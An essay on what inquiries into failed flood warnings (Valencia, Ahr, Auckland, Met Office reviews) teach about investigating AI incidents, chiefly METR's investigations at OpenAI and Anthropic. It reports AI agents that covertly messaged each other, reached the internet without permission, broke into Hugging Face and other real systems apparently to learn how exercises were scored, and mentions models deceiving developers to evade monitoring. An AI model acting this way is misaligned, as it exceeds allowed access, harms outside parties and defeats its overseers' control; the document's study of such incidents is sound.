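# What inquiries into failed flood and storm warnings teach about investigating AI incidents

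## Warning failures, inquiries and AI incidents

After a flood or storm kills people, governments usually want to know why the warnings did not save them. Sometimes nobody foresaw the danger. In a warning failure, a forecaster, river engineer or official had information that could have supported a warning, but the people at risk received nothing they could use in time. An inquiry is the formal investigation that follows, whether a judge, a parliament or the weather service itself runs it.

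Some recent AI incidents call for the same sort of investigation. Many involve agents, AI systems that carry out tasks by taking actions such as running code or using websites. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI had missed or failed to act on several earlier signs, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), and Anthropic and Meta soon disclosed that their own models had hacked real systems during tests. Investigators must work out who knew what, who should have acted and what must change. Flood investigators have asked those questions for decades, with mixed results, and much of their work is public.

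### The warning chain

A forecast describes what the weather or a river will do, while a warning tells people about a threat so that they can respond to it. Someone has to detect the hazard, and someone has to forecast where it will go and how bad it will be. An official then decides whether to warn, a message goes out, and the people at risk act on it or don't. One organisation seldom handles all these steps. *A value chain approach to optimising early warning systems*, from the United Nations Office for Disaster Risk Reduction (UNDRR), describes a chain of organisations with different objectives, responsibilities and expertise. Information can be lost each time one passes a warning to the next, and many people in the middle of the chain both use warnings and make them. For example, a city's emergency manager receives a warning from the weather service and then has to write another for the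 city.

Detection can fail when the measuring instrument fails. On the evening of 14 July 2021, the river Ahr in western Germany knocked out the gauge at Altenahr while the water was still rising, leaving the people who relied on it without measurements.

Forecasts have improved a great deal, but 360info gives the rain over the Chinese city of Zhengzhou in July 2021 as an example of the extremes that forecasters still struggle to predict. About 200 millimetres fell there in a single hour. There is also an awkward trade-off, since a longer lead time usually means a less certain forecast. A forecaster who waits for confidence uses up the hours that people need to get out. (Zhengzhou was not purely a forecasting problem; investigators later faulted city officials too.)

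The German flood also shows how decisions can fail after a warning is sent. Resilience First (2022), a British business network, pointed out that the European Flood Awareness System sent specific warnings for the worst-hit regions four days before the downpour began. The flood killed 184 people in Germany, 135 of them in the state of Rhineland-Palatinate. The federal interior minister, Horst Seehofer, said the warnings had gone to the local authorities, who were responsible for deciding how to respond, and saw no fundamental problem with the system. Resilience First argued, by contrast, that the warning technology often works but the people in charge act too slowly because of fear, groupthink, departmental silos or an inability to imagine something outside their experience. Its commentary appeared six months after the flood, long before the parliamentary committees had finished, and doesn't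 establish which of those causes operated in the Ahr valley, but it correctly places the failure between the warning and the response.

Warnings can arrive late, or their wording can mean different things to different people. In Valencia, Spain, on 29 October 2024, the regional government's alert reached mobile phones at 20:11, when the flood had already killed many of its victims. Argentina's weather service once gave a group of decision-makers the same written warning and asked them to draw the affected area on a map, and each drew a different area.

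The last step is for people to act on the warning. The US National Weather Service issued a flash flood warning for Kerr County, Texas, at 1:14 a.m. on 4 July 2025, when most people in the cabins and campsites along the Guadalupe River were asleep.

### Five kinds of inquiry

Stark (2019), in *Policy learning and the public inquiry*, defines public inquiries as temporary working groups that governments create, mandate and make independent in order to find facts, hold people to account or develop lessons for policy. These aims conflict. Scholars of law and public administration have long complained that looking for someone to blame undermines learning, but Stark, after 100 interviews about four inquiries in Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the UK, thinks inquiries teach governments more than their reputation suggests. His definition best fits commissions. Governments and courts can also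 use other kinds of investigation, which differ most in what investigators can force people to hand over, though the details vary by country.

A commission with legal powers exists to give a full public account of one disaster. In Britain, the chair of an inquiry under the Inquiries Act 2005 can order people to testify and produce documents, and disobeying is a crime. The Act bars the inquiry from ruling on anyone's civil or criminal liability. Australian governments often use such commissions, and Queensland appointed one within weeks of its 2010–11 floods.

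A **parliamentary committee** examines political responsibility, including whether a minister should have acted and whether the law needs changing. German committees of inquiry can summon witnesses and call for government files under rules borrowed from criminal procedure, and committees of the US Congress can legally compel testimony or records by subpoena. Committee members belong to parties that usually have a stake in the findings.

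**Criminal courts** decide guilt. Their investigations have the strongest powers of any inquiry, because police and prosecutors can search offices and seize phones and computers. But the person who knows most may be a suspect, who can refuse to talk. A court also has to tie specific offences to specific people, so it may have few grounds to convict anyone when a disaster results from small failures at many organisations. Still, a French court convicted the mayor of La Faute-sur-Mer, a coastal town where 29 people died in storm Xynthia in 2010.

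In an **agency self-review**, an organisation examines its own performance to improve it. The US National Weather Service does this after major events and calls the result a service assessment. These reviews are quick, and the reviewers understand the work. But they can require cooperation only from their own colleagues, and they have the same employer as the people they are reviewing.

A **permanent safety board** has its own staff and legal access to evidence. It investigates accidents to prevent them from happening again and leaves questions of guilt to others. The model comes from aviation, where Britain set up its accident investigation body in 1915 (Macrae, 2021, *From Blade Runners to Tin Kickers*). Most weather disasters fall outside the remit of transport boards, but some do not. When the cargo ship El Faro sank in Hurricane Joaquin in 2015, killing all 33 people aboard, the US National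 Transportation Safety Board looked closely at the forecasts the captain had on board and how old they were.

One flood can lead to several investigations at once, and these can interfere with each other. For example, a witness who fears prosecution will be careful about what they tell a committee.

### AI incidents and who investigates them

An inquiry into a flood can take for granted that a flood happened. With AI, people still disagree about which events count. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly rich countries, has offered a definition as a global benchmark, and Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, compare it with its rivals. For the OECD, an AI incident is an event, a circumstance or a series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of one or more AI systems leads, directly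 or indirectly, to at least one of four harms:

- injury or other harm to the health of a person or group;
- disruption to the running of critical infrastructure;
- a violation of human rights, or of laws that protect fundamental, labour or intellectual property rights;
- harm to property, communities or the environment.

This definition covers harm that an AI system causes indirectly or without malfunctioning, but the harm must have happened. It excludes near misses, which are events that could have caused harm but did not. The European Union's legal category of "serious incident" excludes them too.

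Other definitions include near misses. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue, accepts events of "near harm". Wei and Heim's *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* counts anything that did or could have caused harm to people, property or the environment. California's law covers only some near misses. Its "critical safety incident" includes loss of control of a frontier model, one of the most capable systems, but only if someone dies or suffers bodily injury. It also includes a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, even if nobody is hurt, provided that this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially raises the risk of catastrophe. New York has adopted the same definition. Under these rules, if agents broke into another company's servers but hurt nobody, the break-in could fall outside the category unless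 the deception clause or the one on catastrophic harm applied.

The argument for excluding near misses is mainly that companies and authorities would have more reports to read. The argument for including them is that harms that look trivial individually can add up, and Sidhu and colleagues observe that mature high-risk industries routinely monitor near misses, while AI has no widely adopted equivalent. To anyone studying warning failures, the argument for including them looks stronger, because near misses provide early signals. A river that almost overtops a levee leaves a mark that anyone can inspect, but AI agents that escape a test environment without doing damage may leave traces only in the developer's logs. If the escape doesn't count as an incident, outsiders have little reason to ask for those logs.

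For now, AI developers do most of the investigating themselves. OpenAI examined the Hugging Face intrusion with advisers including the security firm CrowdStrike, and summarised its findings in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Two people from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and one from the research group Redwood Research also spent a total of six days on OpenAI's premises for METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). European law requires providers to investigate their own incidents, but according to *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) it does not specifically require providers of AI systems to report what they find. Prosecutors and politicians have begun to investigate too. On 24 August the Alabama Attorney General (2026) announced a subpoena to OpenAI, and California had issued its own by early October,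 according to Abdullahi's *California Subpoenas OpenAI Over AI Cybersecurity Risks* (2026). Senator Josh Hawley opened a probe in September, as Kapko reported in *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach* (2026). In Australia, where an OpenAI agent had breached a government health portal, the prime minister said an inquiry would consider whether OpenAI could face criminal charges, according to Broadband Breakfast's *OpenAI's Breach of Australian Health Department Website Prompts Rebuke From Prime Minister* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic then appeared before a parliamentary committee there, as White reported in *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach*. A permanent safety board for AI has been proposed but not created.

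### How far the comparison holds

In both kinds of case, the warning chain broke between detection and response. In late May, an OpenAI team noticed agents leaving each other messages and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert about suspicious activity, and Axios reports that on-call staff decided the evaluation could continue. When a security incident was opened on 5 July, the leaders handling it did not know about the improvised message board or understand what the messages meant, according to OpenAI. A German district official with a four-day-old flood warning was in a similar position. Both situations look clearer in hindsight, and how much clearer is a serious question for any investigator.

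There seems to be no published work that draws lessons for AI directly from inquiries into flood warnings. The closest is CleanTechnica's *The Real AI Safety Discussion That Just Isn’t Happening* (2026), which briefly likens the AI industry to a levee builder who ignores the evacuation plan, to make a point about emergency response. In the Oman Observer's *Warning lights on AI are blinking again* (2026), a former head of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency compared the summer's AI incidents with the signals that officials missed before the September 11 attacks, the Challenger explosion and the Fukushima meltdown. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) reports that China classifies AI security incidents alongside natural disasters, but this too is for managing emergencies.

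Writers who care about investigating AI incidents nearly always look to aviation. Macrae wants AI to have something like air crash investigators, who study whole systems and don't assign blame. *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of ways to govern AI systems while they run, reports that the legal scholar Chatzipanagiotis makes a similar case for independent investigators and for separating incident reports from liability. The lessons from floods are therefore drawn by analogy. Nobody has tested them on AI, and each one has to hold despite the differences between the two fields.

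The largest difference is that an AI developer has an interest in the inquiry's outcome and also controls much of the evidence. It owns the system that caused the trouble, most of the records of what the system did, and much of the expertise needed to interpret them. Even METR's independent report includes a statement about what OpenAI redacted. After a storm, rival forecasters, satellites and people on the riverbank can all provide evidence of how much rain fell. The developer also helped create the hazard. OpenAI found evidence that its training may have rewarded some of the behaviour that led to the intrusion, whereas a weather service does not cause the storms it forecasts. Dams are the closest parallel, since their operators decide how much water to release, but they are the exception.

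AI incidents are also harder to delimit. A flood happens at a known place and time, and its dead can be listed. *The coordination gap in frontier AI safety policies* (2026) draws a similar contrast between AI harms and nuclear accidents or disease outbreaks, since an AI security failure may spill over into another field, or psychological harm may build up slowly among vulnerable people. The same paper notes that older safety regimes had decades to build trust, while AI institutions have to exist before the disasters that usually lead to their creation. None of the 2026 break-ins is known to have killed anyone, which is fortunate but also removes the pressure from bereaved families that has forced many reluctant governments to open their files.

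Flood and storm disasters that led to substantial inquiries include the following.

| Place | Year | Deaths | Kind of inquiry |
|---|---|---|---|
| La Faute-sur-Mer, France | 2010 | 29 | Criminal court |
| Queensland, Australia | 2010–11 | 33, with 3 missing | Commission with legal powers |
| Germany | 2021 | 184 | Parliamentary committees in two states; criminal investigation |
| Henan province, China, including Zhengzhou | 2021 | 398 dead or missing | Central government investigation team |
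| Valencia, Spain | 2024 | About 230 | Criminal investigation by a judge; parliamentary committees |
| Central Texas, United States | 2025 | More than 130 | State legislative committees |

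## Who appoints the investigators and sets their limits

Governments and companies almost always call their inquiries independent. The word covers several separate arrangements, and an inquiry can be strong on one and hopeless on another, so it is worth asking about each:

- Who appoints the investigators, and can that person dismiss them?
- Who pays?
- Who writes the terms of reference, the written instructions that fix which questions, dates and bodies an inquiry may examine?
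- Who controls access to the records and to the people who know what happened?
- Who may edit the report, or stop its publication?
- Will the investigators later need the goodwill of the people they are investigating?

Few inquiries do well on all six questions. Even under Britain's Inquiries Act, a minister appoints the chair, sets the terms of reference after consulting the chair, funds the inquiry and can end it early. While Parliament was considering the bill in 2005, Peter Cory, a retired Canadian Supreme Court judge who had examined killings in Northern Ireland, warned that such powers would make a meaningful inquiry impossible. In practice, inquiries under the Act have embarrassed many governments. The chair can compel evidence and is often a senior or retired judge who needs no favours from anyone. An inquiry can therefore be sound despite a bad answer to one question, but that answer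 suggests where to look for gaps in the findings.

### Weather services that review themselves

In the early hours of 16 October 1987, a storm killed 18 people in Britain and brought down an estimated 15 million trees. The previous evening's forecasts had not prepared the public for a storm this severe, and newspapers criticised the Met Office, the national weather service. The Defence Secretary set up the enquiry, and he was also answerable for the Met Office, which was then part of the Ministry of Defence. The Met Office investigated its own forecasts. Two outsiders, the mathematician Sir Peter Swinnerton-Dyer and Robert Pearce, a professor of meteorology at Reading University, then assessed its work.

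The arrangement suited technical questions. Forecasters knew where their data had been sparse and how their computer models had behaved, and the two assessors could tell a sound explanation from an excuse. The enquiry led to more observations from ships, aircraft, buoys and satellites over the ocean south and west of Britain, and to improvements to the models.

Any weather service would also have welcomed these remedies. The enquiry concerned the Met Office's own work and largely did not examine what happened after a warning was issued, such as what councils, railways and electricity companies would have done with an earlier one. The assessors started from an account that the Met Office had written, and outsiders in that position can catch errors in the account more easily than they can notice a question that nobody asked. The two sides were also fairly close, since a British professor of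 meteorology can hardly avoid dealing with the Met Office.

The US National Weather Service may order a service assessment when weather kills people, does widespread economic damage or draws unusual attention to the agency's performance. Most team members are agency employees, usually from offices outside the affected area, though a social scientist or an emergency manager from elsewhere may join them. They interview forecasters, broadcasters, local officials and residents, then list what worked and what should change. This arrangement does about as badly as possible on the six questions, because the agency itself decides whether to investigate, picks and pays the investigators, gives them access to its files and approves what they write.

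On 22 May 2011 a tornado killed about 160 people in Joplin, Missouri, although forecasters had issued a warning 17 minutes before it touched down. The team that assessed the warnings interviewed residents and learned that most had not taken shelter at the first siren, because they had heard sirens too often before and looked for a second sign that the danger was real. The National Weather Service then began testing warnings that bluntly describe the expected damage. A lawyer looking for a breach of duty would probably have stopped investigating after learning that the warning came 17 minutes ahead, which looked like a success.

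The review of Hurricane Sandy, which struck New Jersey and New York in October 2012, went less smoothly. The agency first appointed a team co-led by an outsider, Mike Smith of the private forecasting company AccuWeather, then disbanded it within days. A later in-house team, without Smith, examined the most disputed decision. Forecasters had not issued hurricane warnings for the coast of New Jersey and New York because they expected Sandy to lose its tropical character before landfall. The team found that the lack of hurricane warnings had confused people, and the agency changed its rules. But nobody outside the agency could have stopped it from disbanding the first team, and doing so raised suspicion, which the later report, though decent, could not entirely dispel.

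Employees are also badly placed to ask about budgets, staffing or their own leaders' decisions. An outside board does not have this problem. After the cargo ship El Faro sank, the National Transportation Safety Board sent the Weather Service recommendations on hurricane forecasting that the service had not asked for.

### When politicians set the terms

Floods in Auckland, New Zealand, killed four people on 27 January 2023. The mayor, Wayne Brown, drew heavy criticism for declaring an emergency late in the evening and for telling the public little before then. Brown, the person with the most to lose from a review of the response, commissioned one himself. Mike Bush, a former head of the New Zealand police, led it.

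Bush criticised him all the same. His report, published that April, found that the council's emergency managers had not been prepared for a flood of that size and speed, and that the mayor had underestimated how much his visible leadership mattered. Bush's reputation didn't depend on the council, and the failures had been so public that a gentle report would have looked ridiculous. An appointer with a conflict of interest is less dangerous in those conditions than when the important facts are still secret.

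The review covered only the first hours and days of the response, so it could not explain why the stormwater system failed to cope or why so many houses stood in the flood's path. Answering those questions would mean examining decades of planning decisions involving many more people than one mayor. Bush also had no legal power to compel anyone to give evidence. A mayor's support for a review makes that power less necessary, but it still matters when witnesses belong to other organisations.

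The Valencian parliament had much stronger powers when it set up a commission on the flood of October 2024. Spanish criminal law makes it an offence to ignore a summons from a regional parliament's commission of inquiry. But a commission also has to decide whom to summon, and here the majority consisted of the conservative People's Party (PP), which ran the regional government, and the far-right party Vox, whose support the regional president, Carlos Mazón, needed to stay in office. The two parties approved a list of witnesses that left out the victims' associations, according to Ara's *The DANA judge accuses Pradas and Argüeso of "botched negligence"*, a report in a Catalan newspaper. (DANA is the Spanish acronym for the type of storm.)

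Vox's spokesman in the parliament, José María Llanos, said that associations formed the day after a tragedy usually represent interested parties and not the people truly affected. The regional government's spokeswoman, Susana Camarero, said that some of the associations were markedly partisan. The two political parties pointed out that Christian Lesaec, president of an association representing 271 people, had once been on a local election list for the rival coalition Compromís. Lesaec replied that anyone who thought political parties controlled the association knew very little about it or its members. The association said it would sue Llanos for libel and slander.

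Even if the parties were right about Lesaec's politics, a commission made up entirely of party politicians had no good grounds to object to a partisan witness, and it could have asked him about his politics in public. Survivors and bereaved families also know things that officials don't, such as when the alert reached them, what they took it to mean and what they were doing when the water came. That evidence is central because the alert arrived after many of the victims had died. The commission could still question officials, including Mazón, who appeared in November 2025, soon after announcing that he would resign. But it had left itself without the witnesses best able to contradict them. Fortunately, a criminal court was also gathering evidence at the time.

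The source of funding does not seem to have made much difference to the findings in any of these four cases. Public bodies paid for all four inquiries, usually the same bodies whose conduct was in question, and some of the reports were still frank. Scope and the choice of witnesses did more to shape what the inquiries found. This is useful to remember when an AI company and its investigators stress that the investigators were not paid.

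### The investigation of the Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents through ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises. OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated from one another, but about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages. About 700 of these then attacked Hugging Face, apparently mainly to learn how the exercises were scored. The attack began on 11 July, and Hugging Face had cut off the agents' access by 13 July.

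OpenAI reached an agreement with METR on 29 July, and the outside investigators started work on its premises the same evening. They were Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt, the chief scientist of Redwood Research. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) described their employers as "two independent testing organizations". The organisations were separate, but it is harder to say whether the investigation was independent.

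METR's finances raise little concern about its independence from OpenAI. It took no payment from the company, but it accepted free credits for running OpenAI's models. It estimates that it used about $400,000 worth, because the investigators relied heavily on AI to read the evidence. That is a large sum, but the credits went into the investigation. METR is funded by donations, and in August it announced that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months.

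OpenAI set the period under investigation as 26 June to 13 July. It told METR that on 26 June a model first gained administrator access to the software repository through which the agents later communicated, but checking this was outside the investigation's scope. Nearly everything the investigators read dated from 7 July or later. Agents had been using unauthorised message boards since May, and their intrusion into OpenAI's systems continued after 13 July, so the agreed dates left out much of the run-up and the aftermath.

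The two sides agreed on seven questions: which models were involved, what instructions the agents had received, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, whether they worked together, and whether the design of the exercises contributed. OpenAI asked for the last one. The agreement excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach, and the quality of OpenAI's own investigation and planned repairs. It also excluded how the behaviour had arisen in training and whether it was part of a wider pattern, although METR had listed both as topics such an investigation should cover.

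METR could not judge how OpenAI's staff had responded to the early signs in May and June. A flood inquiry with the same limit could study the river in great detail but could not ask when officials learned that it was rising. METR also did not see OpenAI's own account of the incident before publication and had no mandate to confirm it. A reader who knows only that outsiders investigated, and that the two reports came out in the same week, could easily assume that METR had checked OpenAI's version.

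OpenAI gave the investigators a generous amount of access but controlled it. They could not search the company's systems themselves, so they asked for data and OpenAI supplied it. They also spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. For the first two visits they had about 285 transcripts, each the record of one agent's run, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After METR pointed out in a draft that this material was incomplete, OpenAI invited the team back for a third visit and provided a broader set, bringing the total to about 1,300 transcripts. OpenAI had originally planned on two days, and the return visits on 5–6 and 15–16 August brought the total to six. METR says it significantly expanded and revised its report as a result.

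This reflects well on OpenAI, but it also shows how much the findings depended on the company's willingness to send another batch. If OpenAI had stopped after the first visit, METR could not have filled the gaps, though it could have complained about them publicly.

OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the report, except for a general description of its scope and terms. METR's private version quoted more than 100 passages from the agents' chains of thought, the text in which a model reasons before it acts. OpenAI limited the public version to 30, citing intellectual property, and METR paraphrased some of the others. OpenAI also cut some background on how it had trained and used the main model involved. METR changed the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to further comments from OpenAI. METR could disclose whether OpenAI had removed anything important,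 and it stated on the first page that, except where the report notes otherwise, OpenAI had removed nothing that mattered to the report's conclusions.

### Can an invited investigator be independent?

Some critics think an investigation on these terms should not be called independent. Arnold and Llerena, two experts quoted by Common Dreams, said that as far as they knew, everyone who had examined the incident had done so "at OpenAI's discretion and with its consent". They argue for a federal body that could compel documents and testimony. They want it to work with groups such as METR, so they object more to the arrangement than to the investigators.

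OpenAI had the right to remove non-public information, which is narrower than a right to remove unwelcome conclusions. So the harsher objection, that OpenAI had editorial control because it could strike out whatever it didn't like, goes a little too far. But nearly everything in a report like this starts out as non-public, and a conclusion is much easier to dismiss without its evidence.

At OpenAI, METR also fell short of its own standard. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR wants outside experts to be able to run the models involved and analyse their training data. Training was outside the scope of the OpenAI investigation. The investigators could run the publicly available model that accounted for about 5% of the agents, but not the internal model that accounted for nearly all the rest. OpenAI had deactivated and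 encrypted that model, and said its own researchers could not use it either.

In a footnote to its reply, METR says that its work relies on strong relationships with companies, and that it was aware it might discourage developers from bringing in outsiders after future incidents. It admits that these concerns "impacted judgment calls" during drafting, editing and redaction. It still stands by its substantive claims and its conclusions on the seven questions, and it regards OpenAI's openness as a strong precedent.

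The admission is to METR's credit, but it is also the critics' best evidence. Readers can't tell which sentences METR toned down, so they can't allow for the changes as they could for a marked redaction. The relationship did continue. In October METR announced that one of its employees and one from Redwood had spent three weeks testing OpenAI's system for monitoring its own agents. The work was useful, and METR needed an invitation to do it. Nothing suggests that METR softened its August findings to get that invitation, but a judge who chairs a flood inquiry doesn't have to think about being invited back.

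METR has a good practical defence. Its investigators were at OpenAI 16 days after the attack ended, while the company's own researchers were still working out what had happened. Few public inquiries start that fast. No government agency had both the mandate and the expertise to investigate, as Arnold and Llerena themselves said, so without OpenAI's consent there would probably have been no outside technical investigation that summer. The report is best read as good evidence of what the agents did between 7 and 13 July, but it provides no evidence either way on how OpenAI handled the warnings it had.

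### METR's investigation at Anthropic

METR's next incident investigation has better terms, at least on paper. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models had broken into real outside systems during security exercises after being told they were in a simulation, and announced that METR would investigate all four. The agreement runs for eight weeks, and the two can agree to extend it. METR may see transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and Anthropic's employees may share confidential information with it. Anthropic also said it intended to give METR as much time as METR thought necessary.

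Access to transcripts from other periods is probably the most valuable of these terms. At OpenAI, METR could not ask whether the July attack was part of something larger because of the agreed dates. At Anthropic, METR can at least look for earlier signs of the same behaviour, as a flood commission can read the reports on previous floods.

Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, found three incidents. In August, before the investigation properly began, staff collecting material for METR came across a set of transcripts that the search had missed, and found a fourth incident in them, dating from January. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious. An organisation preparing its files for an outsider has to work out what it holds, and here that exposed a gap in Anthropic's own review.

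METR does not appear to have reported yet. Its list of updates had nothing on the Anthropic incidents as of 23 November, and its front page showed no report on them on 5 December. An eight-week investigation starting in early September would have ended in early November, so the investigation may have started late or run over, or METR may still be writing it up or negotiating the text.

METR's other work at Anthropic that autumn is a poor guide to how that last stage might go. In October, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team employee-like access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also states that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate and not depend on it financially or operationally. These conditions are sensible, though it is a little odd that the company under evaluation defines independence.

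Anthropic's rights over the text of METR's reviews varied. It could veto or redact the whole of a short review by Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, but it cut nothing, and METR changed none of its conclusions. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) followed a month later and examined how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. Anthropic could redact non-public information from this report, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it might help other developers move faster.

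Anthropic left the text alone when it had a veto, but cut heavily when the material was far more sensitive. The wording of an agreement therefore does not reliably predict how much of the evidence the public will see. METR had the right to disclose the cuts and to say whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. It also wrote that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations. A second outside reader ought to see such evidence.

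## Getting and preserving the records

Even a fully independent investigator depends on evidence that other people kept and handed over. A preservation order forbids people to destroy or change records that an inquiry may need. It must be issued early, because staff replace their phones and security systems record over old footage. A subpoena or similar order compels the holders to produce the records, including embarrassing ones. Sworn testimony fills in what nobody wrote down, and a witness who lies can face prosecution. Protection for witnesses makes it safer to speak candidly, for example by stopping an employer from firing someone who talks to investigators.

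Powers to demand documents and take evidence under oath work badly unless the records have been preserved. An inquiry can't obtain a message that its owner deleted a month earlier, and an oath does little to ensure accurate answers if there are no documents to check them against.

### The Valencia flood

On 29 October 2024 a storm dropped extraordinary amounts of rain inland from Valencia, in eastern Spain. About 230 people died, most of them when the usually dry Poyo ravine overflowed into towns south of the city where it had hardly rained. Mari Carmen Pérez, a 56-year-old cleaner, received the regional government's alert moments after the water burst through her door (ABC News, *Flood survivors say regional Spanish officials waited too long to warn them*).

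The regional government was in charge of the emergency response. Salomé Pradas was the minister responsible, and Emilio Argüeso was her deputy. From about 5 p.m. they met firefighters, river officials and others, some by video link, in a crisis committee called the Cecopi. Mazón, the regional president, was at a lunch with a journalist that lasted almost four hours.

Nuria Ruiz Tobarra, an investigating judge in the flooded town of Catarroja, leads the criminal investigation, in which Pradas and Argüeso are suspects. She has collected evidence from many sources. The regional emergency agency supplied figures showing that more than 15,000 people had called the emergency number, 112, before the alert went out, according to The Olive Press' *Revealed* (2025). Ara's *The DANA judge sees "overwhelming evidence" of negligence by Pradas* reported 2,438 calls between 5 and 6 p.m. alone. Pradas supplied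 her call log, which Ara's *The DANA judge* describes, and her WhatsApp messages, some of which appear in Ara's *Mazón's right-hand man when Pradas wanted to impose a lockdown*. After the judge ordered a handwriting test of notes on a draft of the alert, Pradas admitted writing them and asked to skip the test, according to Diari València's *Salomé Pradas admits writing Es-Alert notes*. The judge also asked the news agency EFE exactly when it had sent out its reports that day, which gave her a record of times that no official controlled.

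The video took longer to obtain. A production company working for the emergency agency had filmed parts of the day with sound, but the agency did not give the judge all the footage. The company itself sent the court more in October 2025, according to TodoAlicante's *Judge Receives Remaining Videos from Cecopi* (2025).

### From draft to alert

Much of what is known about the alert comes from Jorge Suárez, the deputy director of emergencies, who was in the room. He testified to the judge in December 2025 (Rallo, 2025, *Key Official in Dana Management on Pradas*). In March 2026 he answered questions from a committee of the Spanish Congress, whose chair reminded him of his legal duty to tell the truth. The official transcript suggests he was a careful witness (Congreso de los Diputados, 2026). He could not swear that he had used the name of the alert system, ES-Alert, when he first proposed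 a mass message, but he knew that recordings existed. He had also checked the draft's metadata to find out when the file was created.

The table combines his evidence, the messages and call log, Ara Balears' *This was the minute-by-minute report of the DANA day* (2025), and a court order quoted in La Marea's *La jueza de la dana* (2025).

| Time | What happened | Evidence | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
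| 17:10–17:15 | Suárez proposes a message to phones around Utiel, where people are stranded on roofs | Video of the meeting; testimony | Congreso de los Diputados; Ara |
| By 17:45 | Suárez has written a text telling people to move to higher ground | Notebook; time from testimony | Rallo |
| 18:14–18:19 | Staff create a file with a new draft, which tells people to stay at home | File metadata | Congreso de los Diputados |
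| 18:38 | Staff email the draft to the room that operates ES-Alert | Email | Congreso de los Diputados |
| 18:43 | The river authority emails a warning about the Poyo ravine | Email | Ara Balears |
| By 19:07 | A message is on the alert platform | Testimony | Rallo |
| About 19:45 | Pradas gives the go-ahead but wants everyone to agree | Testimony | Rallo |
| 19:55 | Pradas tells Mazón's chief of staff that an alert is going out | WhatsApp message | Ara |
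| 20:10 | Pradas and Mazón speak by phone | Call log | Ara |
| 20:11 | The alert goes out and advises people to avoid travel | Court order | La Marea |
| 20:57 | A second alert tells people to stay at home and in high places | Newspaper reconstruction | Ara Balears |

The machine-recorded times are the most reliable. They show that the alert went out 93 minutes after the draft was emailed. Newspapers differ on when the committee decided to send an alert. Ara has put the decision at 17:45 and Ara Balears at 18:36. This difference is unsurprising if the decision emerged from a long discussion and nobody wrote it down.

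Investigators have to fill gaps of this kind with testimony. Suárez told Congress that his staff had instructions not to send the message without authorisation from the head of the emergency plan. Ara's *A technician, regarding the DANA alert* reported that a technician told the judge the instruction came from Pradas. Investigators also have to establish whether anyone read an email, because its timestamp shows only when it arrived.

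### Testimony that the records corrected

Pradas told the judge in April 2025 that "nobody warned us about the Poyo ravine", according to The Olive Press' *Dramatic testimony from sacked emergency chiefs in 'blame game'* (2025). As a suspect, she could choose which questions to answer, and she answered only her own lawyer's. The production company's footage, reported in Ara's *New videos confirm that Pradas knew about the danger of the ravines*, later undermined her account. In it, Suárez tells her at around midday about official alerts for the river Magro and the Poyo, and she takes notes, misspelling Poyo as "Pollo". Just before 2 p.m., a technician says the danger is what the ravines carry, and she agrees that this worries them most.

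Her claim was false as she stated it, but a narrower claim about the ravine overflowing, rather than about the midday alert, may be true. Ara Balears reports that overwhelmed technicians did not pass on news of the overflow in the evening, partly because they were not authorised to interrupt the meeting.

In November 2025 José Manuel Cuenca, Mazón's chief of staff, testified that he and Pradas had not discussed sending an alert. But Pradas's messages, which the judge requested after she gave a television interview, showed her telling him about the alert at 19:55. A minute earlier he had told her not to order people to stay indoors. When the judge recalled him on 12 December, he said that the messages lacked context and that he had merely expressed legal doubts, according to Ara's *The judge in the DANA case summons Feijóo as a witness* (2025). His own phone might have supplied the context,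 but he had deleted its messages and call logs, as Ara's *Pradas claims she felt pressured by Mazón's team during the DANA storm* reported.

Mazón said he had spoken with Pradas throughout the day, but her log shows that they first spoke at 17:37 and that she tried and failed to reach him between 18:30 and 19:43. He also said he did not know of the first deaths until well into the early hours. In July 2026 the court added his messages with María José Catalá, the mayor of Valencia, to the case. At 23:20 he had told her that there would be many dead, "dozens", according to RTVE's *Mazón, a la alcaldesa de Valencia durante la dana* (2026). That is a prediction, but it is hard to reconcile with his account.

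The evidence that corrected these accounts usually came from a copy that someone else had kept. Pradas still had the messages that Cuenca had deleted, Catalá had Mazón's messages, and the contractor had the agency's video. But a second copy can also be incomplete. El Cronista reported that Alberto Núñez Feijóo, the national leader of Mazón's party, at first gave the court only Mazón's side of their conversation.

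When there was no second copy, the evidence could disappear. Mazón's office maintains that he was in the presidential palace in the early evening, before he left for the crisis centre. The palace's security cameras might have confirmed this, but its staff had erased the footage, as Spanish data protection rules generally require within a month. When Suárez heard about the erasure, he and his colleagues saved the crisis centre's footage, which shows Mazón arriving at 20:28. "It was our decision just in case," he told the judge. An order in the first weeks after the flood could have saved both sets of footage.

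### What the White House withheld after Hurricane Katrina

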